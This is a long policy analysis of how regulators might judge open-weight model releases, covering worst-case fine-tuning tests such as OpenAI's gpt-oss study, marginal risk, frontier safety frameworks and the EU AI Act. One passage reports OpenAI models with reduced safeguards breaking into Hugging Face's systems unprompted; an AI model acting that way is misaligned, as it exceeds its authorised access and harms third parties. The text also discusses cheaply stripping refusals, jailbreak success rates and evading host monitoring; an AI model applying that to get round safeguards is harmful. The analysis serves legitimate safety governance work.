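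Even a valid bound might be too loose to use. If D included refusals, f would have to allow for losing most of them after very little training. Judged by that bound, almost any fine-tuned model would exceed a strict limit, whatever its modifier had actually done.

For open weights, a developer could still take the more modest step of testing its model after common changes, such as quantization to 8 and 4 bits and fine-tuning on several harmless datasets, and publishing the results. A business that made only the listed changes could rely on those results and repeat only a short check of refusals, which would spare it most of the work of a new evaluation. However, tests of harmless changes would not stop anyone from deliberately removing the refusals, or show how dangerous the resulting model could be.

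## Can a rule cover every model reachable within a budget?

The most direct way to learn how dangerous a modified model could be is to make one. A rule based on the reachable set would turn this into a condition of release. Let r(θ) again stand for the risk a model poses, and R_B(θ₀) for everything that someone can make from the released checkpoint within budget B. The regulator would judge the release by

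W_B(θ₀) = the highest r(θ) of any θ in R_B(θ₀),

and the developer could publish the weights only if this worst case stayed below a limit L. Under such a rule, it doesn't matter how far a modified model is from the original, so a version without refusals can't pass as harmless merely because its abilities are unchanged. The drawback is that nobody can calculate W_B(θ₀). Someone has to search for it.

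### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The best-documented search is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker may modify. (Hadley, who knew of no major developer that had published an attempt to strip its own model, seems to have missed this study.)

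OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then played the attacker, with the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

The team first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then made two specialized versions. One got further training in biology and in using a web browser. The other was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

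Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI o3, a leading closed model at the time. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards. They also added three open-weight models to the biology comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

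| The specialized version compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | slightly better on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| OpenAI o3 | one point better on one of four tests, worse on the others | about three points worse on professional-level challenges |
| Open-weight models | generally the best, mostly by small margins | no comparison |
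| Human experts | still worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | no comparison |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking result was weak for reasons that matter when designing such a test. gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Most failures were general, such as losing track of time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general skills of this kind. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

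Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed. A modification budget therefore has to cover the cost of running the model as well as training it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified models had not reached "High" capability in either field, and OpenAI released the weights. In biology, "High" roughly means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

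### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

Some of the changes made the search more thorough. For example, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, the area where the model had been weakest. OpenAI declined a reviewer's suggestion to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best, because it expected little further gain.

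METR's review did not cover whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see the modified model's scores but can't check how close it came to failing. In terms of the rule above, OpenAI published an estimate of W_B(θ₀) but not L. A company can keep its limit private when it is deciding about its own model, but a legal rule would need a limit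 that other people could apply.

METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out, in which a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights. METR was not asked to consider what others could then do with those weights.

### How large a budget?

OpenAI's "seven figures" could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 hourly rate used for Model A. A budget of $1 million would pay for about a quarter of that computing, and $9 million would pay for more than twice as much. At the upper end, the attacker could afford the computing to train a comparable model from scratch, but would still face the obstacles of expertise, data and the cost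 of failed attempts.

A budget of $1 million would cover removing Model A's refusals but not the $5.6 million specialization, while $9 million would cover both. Two evaluators who both assumed a seven-figure budget could therefore test very different models, so a regulator would have to name a specific figure.

A budget set at 1% of the original training compute would be $2.8 million for Model A but only $42,000 for gpt-oss. Attackers don't have more money when they download a larger model, so a percentage is a poor measure of what they can afford. Dollars are a better measure, although the amount of computing they buy changes with prices.

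*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, divides the people involved into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams that can fine-tune a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. OpenAI's assumed attacker falls between the last two groups.

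Ordinary users can run whatever a professional team has published, as Tse and colleagues point out. The budget therefore has to reflect what people are likely to spend on versions they publish, rather than what whichever of these groups is most likely to cause harm can spend. Those who publish may spend far more money than any malicious user has.

### Chains of published modifications

Suppose a company makes θ₁ from θ₀ and publishes it, someone else makes θ₂ from θ₁, and so on. If each modifier spends at most B, then

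total cost of reaching θₙ ≤ n × B,

but the last modifier pays only for the last step. A test of θ₀ with budget B may never find θₙ, even though someone with that budget eventually produces it.

Without other people's help, a modifier with $1,000 can only remove Model A's refusals. But if a start-up spends $5.6 million specializing Model A in biology and publishes the weights, the same modifier can make a biology specialist without refusals for about $140. The start-up may have had no bad intentions and may have kept every safeguard intact.

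Developers also build such chains themselves. A post on the Kimi website describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used for post-training. The extra post-training raised the score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks from about 56% to 61%. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, anyone can use the improved model without repeating that work.

A regulator could test the first release with a budget large enough to cover whatever a well-funded company might add. This would make the original developer responsible for ambitious projects that may never happen. Alternatively, the regulator could require a separate test for each published modification, with a budget that covers only the next step. That would have caught the start-up's model before its release. It would not catch an anonymous modifier who ignores the rule, so the budget for every test should at least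 cover removing the model's refusals. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts that cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI assumed.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

If the most dangerous model that an evaluator manages to make has risk Ŵ, then

Ŵ ≤ W_B(θ₀).

As with tests of tamper resistance, a dangerous result can show that a release fails, but a reassuring one can't show that it passes.

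Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they might have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the software around the model was simple. They also suggest that more pretraining, perhaps on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have improved the model more than their method did. OpenAI has some of the best training methods, so these gaps would probably be larger at most other companies.

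Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on the worst case. It may give a good idea of the most that users could extract by prompting alone, but it puts no upper bound on what better training could achieve.

The rule would also reward poor searches, because a developer with a weak team, or one that stops early, will find a lower Ŵ and pass more easily. An outside body would need to run the search itself or at least check that it was competent. METR's review of OpenAI's experiments was a step in this direction, but METR did not run its own.

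Most of the prominent tests of open-weight models in 2026 have measured what the models could do as they were, not how much more dangerous further training could make them. In July, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 after its launch as an online service and before the planned release of its weights. That was the right time to test the models reachable from it within a budget, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation of Kimi K3 itself. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to TechInformed, but failed all 41 tasks at the hardest stage, which required running code of its own choice inside the target. The best models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41.

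A score of zero can be misleading when a model's weights are about to become public. Vonk describes Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.2 scored zero on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. Its successor, GLM-5.3, succeeded on 4%, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 6%. The zero doesn't show whether further training could have given GLM-5.2 some of that ability. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set but made meaningful progress on them. An evaluator applying a reachable-set rule would have to find out whether further training could turn that progress into success.

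Outside language models, Scale AI has described BioRiskEval, which tests whether fine-tuning can restore dangerous knowledge to open-weight models trained on biological data. It found that some of this knowledge remained in the models' internal layers, where common techniques could recover it.

Results also go out of date as costs fall. If chip prices halved and better methods halved the computing needed, specializing Model A would cost $1.4 million instead of $5.6 million. A cautious regulator would therefore test with a larger budget than today's attackers can afford. If it expected costs to fall fourfold while the model was still worth attacking, it could test with a budget of 4B.

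### Marginal risk

The regulator's testing budget should be too small to train a rival to Model A from scratch. Otherwise, the regulator would be blaming the release for things people could do without it. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a paper on resisting harmful fine-tuning, likewise notes that protecting a released model matters less against attackers who could train their own.

To avoid this, the regulator can subtract what was already possible. Let P be everything already available: public weights, closed models that people can use, textbooks and other sources. Let R_B(P) be the models someone can make from these for B, including models trained from scratch. The release adds the models in

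R_B(P together with θ₀), excluding those in R_B(P).

This includes models made by combining θ₀ with other public weights. Many of the additions will be harmless, so the marginal risk of the release is how much it raises the worst case:

M_B(θ₀) = W_B(P together with θ₀) − W_B(P).

M_B(θ₀) is zero if something equally dangerous was already reachable, even when the release makes thousands of new models possible. The next table gives invented risk scores for Model A, from 0 to 100.

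| Budget | Worst case without the release | Worst case with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| $10 million | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| $3 billion | 90 | 90 | about 0 |

Here the release matters most to people with little money, because it gives them a model they could never have afforded to train. Someone with $3 billion could reproduce Model A for $280 million, so the release saves them only that amount.

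The case for this baseline is strong. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Blocking it would deprive people of a useful model and take little from attackers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, NTIA likewise concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

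In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered both the absolute level of danger and the marginal risk. They found the marginal risk in biology small, because another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. But they trained only gpt-oss toward dangerous abilities and tested the other open models without that training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst case, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. Repeating the full search on every rival would have been fairer but would have multiplied the work.

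The baseline for marginal risk changed while OpenAI was evaluating gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little beyond them. The same weights could have had a higher marginal risk a few weeks earlier. Such changes are common. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models advancing in "a tight loop". A marginal-risk result therefore needs a date, and a developer whose model would fail today may only have to wait for a competitor to release one first.

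### Already available to whom?

Including closed models in P raises a harder problem. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. About five months later, in September 2026, Anthropic compared it with GLM-5.3 on building complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Vonk reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. GLM-5.3 added nothing on this test if the baseline is the most capable model that exists, but it may have added a great deal if the baseline is what an ordinary attacker could use.

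A baseline for misuse should reflect the abilities attackers can actually use. A closed model with strong safeguards should count for less than its full ability, because an attacker has to get around the safeguards and risks losing the account. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so outside confirmation of their figures would be useful.

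Moonshot has adopted a looser baseline. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If the "absolute frontier" includes restricted models like Mythos Preview, an open model could match the best hacking system in the world and still meet this aim.

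### Many small steps

Suppose a regulator lets each release raise the worst case by up to 3 points. The current worst case scores 60, and the regulator considers 80 unacceptable. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the worst case scores 81, even though every developer has followed the rule. Ordinary competition between several companies would be enough to cause this without anyone planning it.

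Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A review can lead to a stricter threshold for future releases, but it can't undo the first seven.

One solution is to measure marginal risk from a fixed date. With a baseline frozen at 60, the second release would already count as adding 6 points. But the second developer would be held responsible for the risk the first one added, and developers would have a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance.

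A ceiling combined with the marginal test would work better. With the ceiling at 80, a release below it could pass no matter how much it added, while a release above it could pass only if it added nothing. The release that took the worst case from 78 to 81 would fail, but a later model that matched something already public at 81 would pass. The rule still depends on measurements that may be too imprecise. Some of the evaluations in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide, so an evaluator could not have distinguished a model that added nothing from one that added 2 points.

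A national regulator also can't control what foreign developers release. Under the combined rule, if a foreign company publishes a model that scores 85, domestic companies can publish models at that level too. That seems right, because blocking them would no longer keep attackers from getting the ability, but it lets the least cautious developer in the world set the baseline for everyone else.

### Would the rule forbid too much?

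gpt-oss passed, so a worst-case test does not automatically rule out a capable open model. But it passed partly because it was behind OpenAI's best work. The company had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as having High capability in biology the month before. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace. With a fixed limit and no marginal test, the rule would eventually block nearly every new open model.

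Judging a release by its most dangerous possible descendant also leaves out how many people would make that model, since W_B(θ₀) is the same for one person or a thousand, and the useful things people do with the other descendants. Tse and colleagues mention benefits to hospitals and companies that need to keep data on their own premises, speakers of languages that large developers neglect, and researchers who need access to a model's internal workings. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit from GLM-5.3. A regulator could weigh these benefits separately from the worst-case test.

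By October 6, 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, sees this as weakening the case for banning them. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is short, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the record so far doesn't show what a better-funded group could build from the weights later.

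A model that fails the test could still be released later. Its developer could first give it to vetted defenders, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or keep it as a hosted service until the baseline catches up. How much this delay helps depends on whether defenders use the time to fix their software. Tse and colleagues would let the limit depend on such preparations, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a badly defended one. This makes sense in principle, but once weights are published, people in both kinds of society can download them.

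The developer can also change the model so that its reachable set is less dangerous. Deccan Chronicle reports that Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the material used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal may have affected only the later stages of training. A low hacking score for the published file would not show whether someone could cheaply add the skill back. Better general ability could even make that easier, because gpt-oss had failed at hacking mostly due to its general weaknesses as an agent. To find out, Moonshot would have to train K3.1 Pro to hack, put the same effort into training Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, and compare the results.

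## What do frontier safety frameworks assess?

AI companies already decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Many publish the policy they use, usually called a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous abilities to tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

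Companies sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires each signatory to write a framework.

The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A law that only required developers to follow their own frameworks would let them change their own obligations.

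### What the texts require

For open weights, it matters what a framework treats as the model, how hard testers must probe it, which changes require a new assessment, and what happens if the weights leave the company. The table includes the framework that Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote for open-weight models.

| Framework | What it assesses | Fine-tuning or removing refusals in tests | What prompts a new assessment | Open release and stolen weights |
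|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | all its public models together, and some internal ones | no stated duty | every 3–6 months, or a "significantly more capable" model | no clause on open release; covers theft and modified weights |
| OpenAI, version 2 | a planned deployment of a model or agent | a version that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | a new frontier model, an unexpected jump in ability, or a major change in deployment | publishing weights counts as a major change; requires security against theft |
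| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | a new frontier model, then its later versions | adds software and other aids to the model | meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | warns that anyone with the weights could remove safeguards |
| EU Code | a model throughout its life, including likely uses in larger systems | must match the effort of relevant attackers; names fine-tuning as one technique | a material change in abilities, tendencies, tools or use; usually every six months for the most capable models | safeguards must suit the release method; security against theft until the weights are public |
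| Concordia AI and Z.ai | the released weights and what others could make from them | simulated tampering | periodic review of the risk threshold | open release is its whole subject |

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced version 3.0, which was published in September 2025. The newer version has a stronger security level and a governance section, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds that section thin. The company still relies mostly on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

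Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control. It builds on a 2025 framework whose test was whether Meta could reduce a critical risk sufficiently "in the proposed deployment context". The same weights could pass that test as a hosted service but fail it as a download. The difference matters for Muse Spark because Meta kept version 1.1 closed and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

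### A checkpoint, a family or a deployment

None of these frameworks assesses only one exact file, and Anthropic's is the furthest from doing so. Its Risk Reports cover every model the company offers to the public on a chosen date, and the company can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model labeled "Model 2". Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings covers the remaining models in about a page.

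This rule covers similar models but doesn't state how different they can be. Anthropic can defend it because it trained all the models and knows how they differ. The developer of an open-weight model would know this only about the versions it made itself.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress rather than a particular model. The company counts it as met if it observes or expects a doubling of that pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research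 is heading.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of heavily redacted reports that cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether the review is required if the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. A legal rule with the same gap would invite disputes over which models it covered.

OpenAI assesses deployments, including how people will access the model. The same checkpoint can therefore need two assessments, one when OpenAI offers it as a service and another when it publishes the weights. This suits open release better than Anthropic's approach does, because publication greatly changes what users can do even though the weights stay the same.

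The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also considers the environment in which a model runs, along with the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. When the weights are public, the environment and the source of the threat could be almost anything, so an assessor has to assume unfavorable ones. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses the risks of open-source models in more depth than the first version did, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

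### How hard testers have to try

OpenAI's framework comes closest to testing the reachable set. Under it, testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it. They should also match their methods to the access attackers will have, which includes fine-tuning if the weights will be public. The gpt-oss study followed this approach, but the framework sets no budget, so OpenAI chose the study's seven-figure budget itself.

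Signatories to the EU Code must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. This is a good principle, but two companies could apply it very differently. One might assume a student with a rented chip, and the other a criminal group with a million dollars.

According to the changelog of Anthropic's policy, an early method devoted 1% of compute to elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. For Model A, that would be enough to remove the refusals but to do only half of the specialization. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Version 3.4 of the policy includes neither the 1% figure nor the general requirement, and it doesn't specify whether testers must fine-tune a model or remove its refusals.

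Anthropic dropped the number because it found that specific methods could go out of date as research advanced. But an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had met the 1% figure, whereas "significant effort", the phrase in the current policy, is much harder to check.

Even a specific rule doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Anthropic (2026) describes several ways it fell short in the policy's first year. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that such techniques can improve a model as much as a lot of extra training would. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't seriously underestimated its models. It disclosed the gaps in an internal report and later published them.

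Companies can also test more strictly than their frameworks require. In 2025, Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4 that lacked the usual training to avoid harm, according to the model's system card. Version 3.4 of the company's framework allows such testing but does not require it.

Testing a model without its safeguards requires creating that model, so the evaluator has to keep it isolated. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A law that required such tests for every open release would also need rules on isolating the models, and some small developers might not be able to meet them.

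### What counts as a change

Companies once used compute to decide when to test again. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 version used a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining.

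Together, the three changes to Model A add 22% to its original training compute, far short of a fourfold increase. The time limit would eventually have applied if Model A's own developer had made the changes, but removing refusals takes hours.

The newer frameworks mostly rely on judgment about capability. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it offers the public a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. If Anthropic had made GLM-5.3, the model might well have met that test, even though Z.ai made it only by fine-tuning an existing model. Change 1 would not meet the test, because it adds no capability.

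The Code comes closer to covering Change 1. It calls for an updated report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Its examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or propensities, and losing most refusals should count as a material change in propensities.

All of this works best when the developer makes the change. If a stranger publishes a stripped version of Model A, Anthropic's trigger doesn't apply, because Anthropic hasn't deployed anything. The Code might require the developer to revise its report if it learned of the stripped version, and it suggests watching software repositories and public forums, among other ways of following a model after release. But a revised report would mostly help the developer make decisions about its next model. A separate compute threshold determines whether the stranger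 takes on duties under EU law.

The Code also lets a signatory skip the independent evaluators it would normally need if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry on the Code, this depends on comparable benchmark scores and on other characteristics such as architecture. A company usually knows enough to make this comparison only for its own models, and possibly for open-weight ones.

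This is a sensible saving for a quantized copy. Judging Change 1 by either benchmark scores or architecture would give the wrong answer. The Code also tells signatories to consider differences in safeguards, so a careful comparison should exclude the stripped version. A regulator would want refusal tests before accepting the claim.

### Stolen weights and published weights

Anthropic's policy addresses theft of model weights but not their open release. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, the case should also cover well-funded groups and "stolen or modified model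 weights".

That would probably require security at about level 4 of the five levels proposed by RAND, a research institute. A company at that level should be able to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

The same standard is useful for judging an open release. Once the weights are public, an attacker doesn't need to steal them, so the developer can't cite security against theft as a safeguard. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that restoring the ability would cost too much, or that attackers could already get equivalent help elsewhere.

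Publishing a model's weights can be worse than having them stolen, because thieves may keep the weights to themselves, while publication lets anyone use an unguarded version. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard for one class of models didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological and chemical threat from these models came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general way around the safeguards than from theft.

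The Code ends a developer's duty to protect a model's weights once the developer publishes them. It also exempts a closed model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Open models lag closed ones by only a few months, so many closed models could qualify within about half a year. How soon depends on how the regulator compares capabilities, since an open model may be more capable overall but worse at hacking.

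One procedure in Anthropic's policy could also apply to open releases. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report. Normally its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Developers of open-weight models often make the same argument, and a similar step would at least mean someone else had examined it.

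### Safeguards that need a host

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is in the weights, and the other three depend on whoever runs the model.

Anthropic's 2024 plans for its stricter safeguards rely heavily on the model's host. The company would vary access by customer. Classifiers, small models trained to recognize harmful material, would check requests and answers in real time and could block them. Slower monitoring would look for misuse in finished conversations. If someone found a new way around the safeguards, Anthropic would update them for all its customers.

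These layers don't have to catch everything. Suppose an attacker needs 367 attempts at a hacking challenge, as Wallace and colleagues estimated in the gpt-oss study, and the host has only a 1% chance of recognizing each one but closes the account the first time it does. If the chances are independent, the attacker makes all 367 attempts without detection with probability

0.99³⁶⁷ ≈ 0.025,

or about one in 40. Real attackers can open new accounts or disguise their requests, so the true figure would be higher. On the attacker's own computer the probability is 1, because there is no host to notice anything.

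Monitoring costs money, so even an honest company that runs published weights has a reason to skip it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

An assessment that counts these safeguards is valid only while the host keeps control of the model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. Even if those safeguards are good enough for a hosted service, they would not justify publishing Astra's weights.

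The Shanghai laboratory's ratings raise the same problem. Its middle, yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but nobody can control the deployment of a model in that zone if its weights are public.

### Staged release

A developer that isn't sure about publishing model weights can give access in steps. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of four versions of GPT-2 between February and November, from smallest to largest. Each step was irreversible, but the early ones involved weaker models, and OpenAI could watch how people used them before deciding on the next.

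The more common approach today is to keep the model the same and widen access to it. The Code's examples include limiting access to vetted users, expanding access gradually as evidence comes in, and not making the weights public at first. A cautious sequence for Model A would be internal use, vetted testers, a public hosted service, and then public release of the weights.

Every step before the last can be at least partly reversed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

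Sharing weights with even a small group risks a public leak. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. If vetted testers only need to use a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines. It can also let testers fine-tune the model there, so they can look for dangerous modifications while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

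Three months as a hosted service without a serious incident is weak evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish, because the host's filters may have stopped most attacks. The hosted period helps find faults in the unmodified model, such as bad advice or unexpected behavior with tools, but it doesn't show how modified versions would behave.

Delay helps most when defenders have a specific use for the time, as software companies did while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. How defenders would use an extra month against biological risks is less clear, because vaccines and laboratory controls take much longer to put in place than a software patch.

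Before releasing the weights, the developer should assess the model again without counting safeguards that only a host can apply. OpenAI's framework is already a step toward this because it treats publication as a change in deployment. If Model A passes only with account bans and live filters, the developer should keep it as a hosted service.

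## How much modification makes a new model in law?

A company that assesses its own models can decide case by case whether a change calls for new tests. Lawmakers also have to consider people who modify a model without any contact with its original developer. They need to know before they start whether their work will create a new model with legal duties attached. Most rules so far base this on the amount of training compute, but they differ on how much is needed and what to compare it with.

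### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the large-scale risk that comes with those models' abilities. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. It says that modifying a model can create a new one, but not how much modification this takes.

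The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an answer. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" for this, the Commission uses

C_mod > C_orig / 3,

where C_mod is the compute spent on the modification and C_orig is the compute spent on training the original.

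For Model A, the threshold is about 6.7×10²⁵ FLOP, or $93 million at $2 per chip-hour. Someone could modify Model A using twenty times the compute of all of Beam's pretraining without crossing it. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently cross the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

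Someone who removes Model A's refusals, as in Change 1, can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat the result as a new model. The FAQ treats one-third as the point where a modifier becomes a provider, and the guidelines give no example of a modifier becoming one below that point. They do allow exceptions to a different threshold, the 10²³ FLOP that normally makes a model general-purpose. Because the one-third threshold is only "indicative", a regulator could still argue that whoever made Change 1 is a provider. Removing refusals takes very little compute but could greatly increase the model's systemic risk, which is one of the three things the underlying standard mentions.

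The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). That update gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, which are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives July 18, 2025, and listed no newer version in May 2026.

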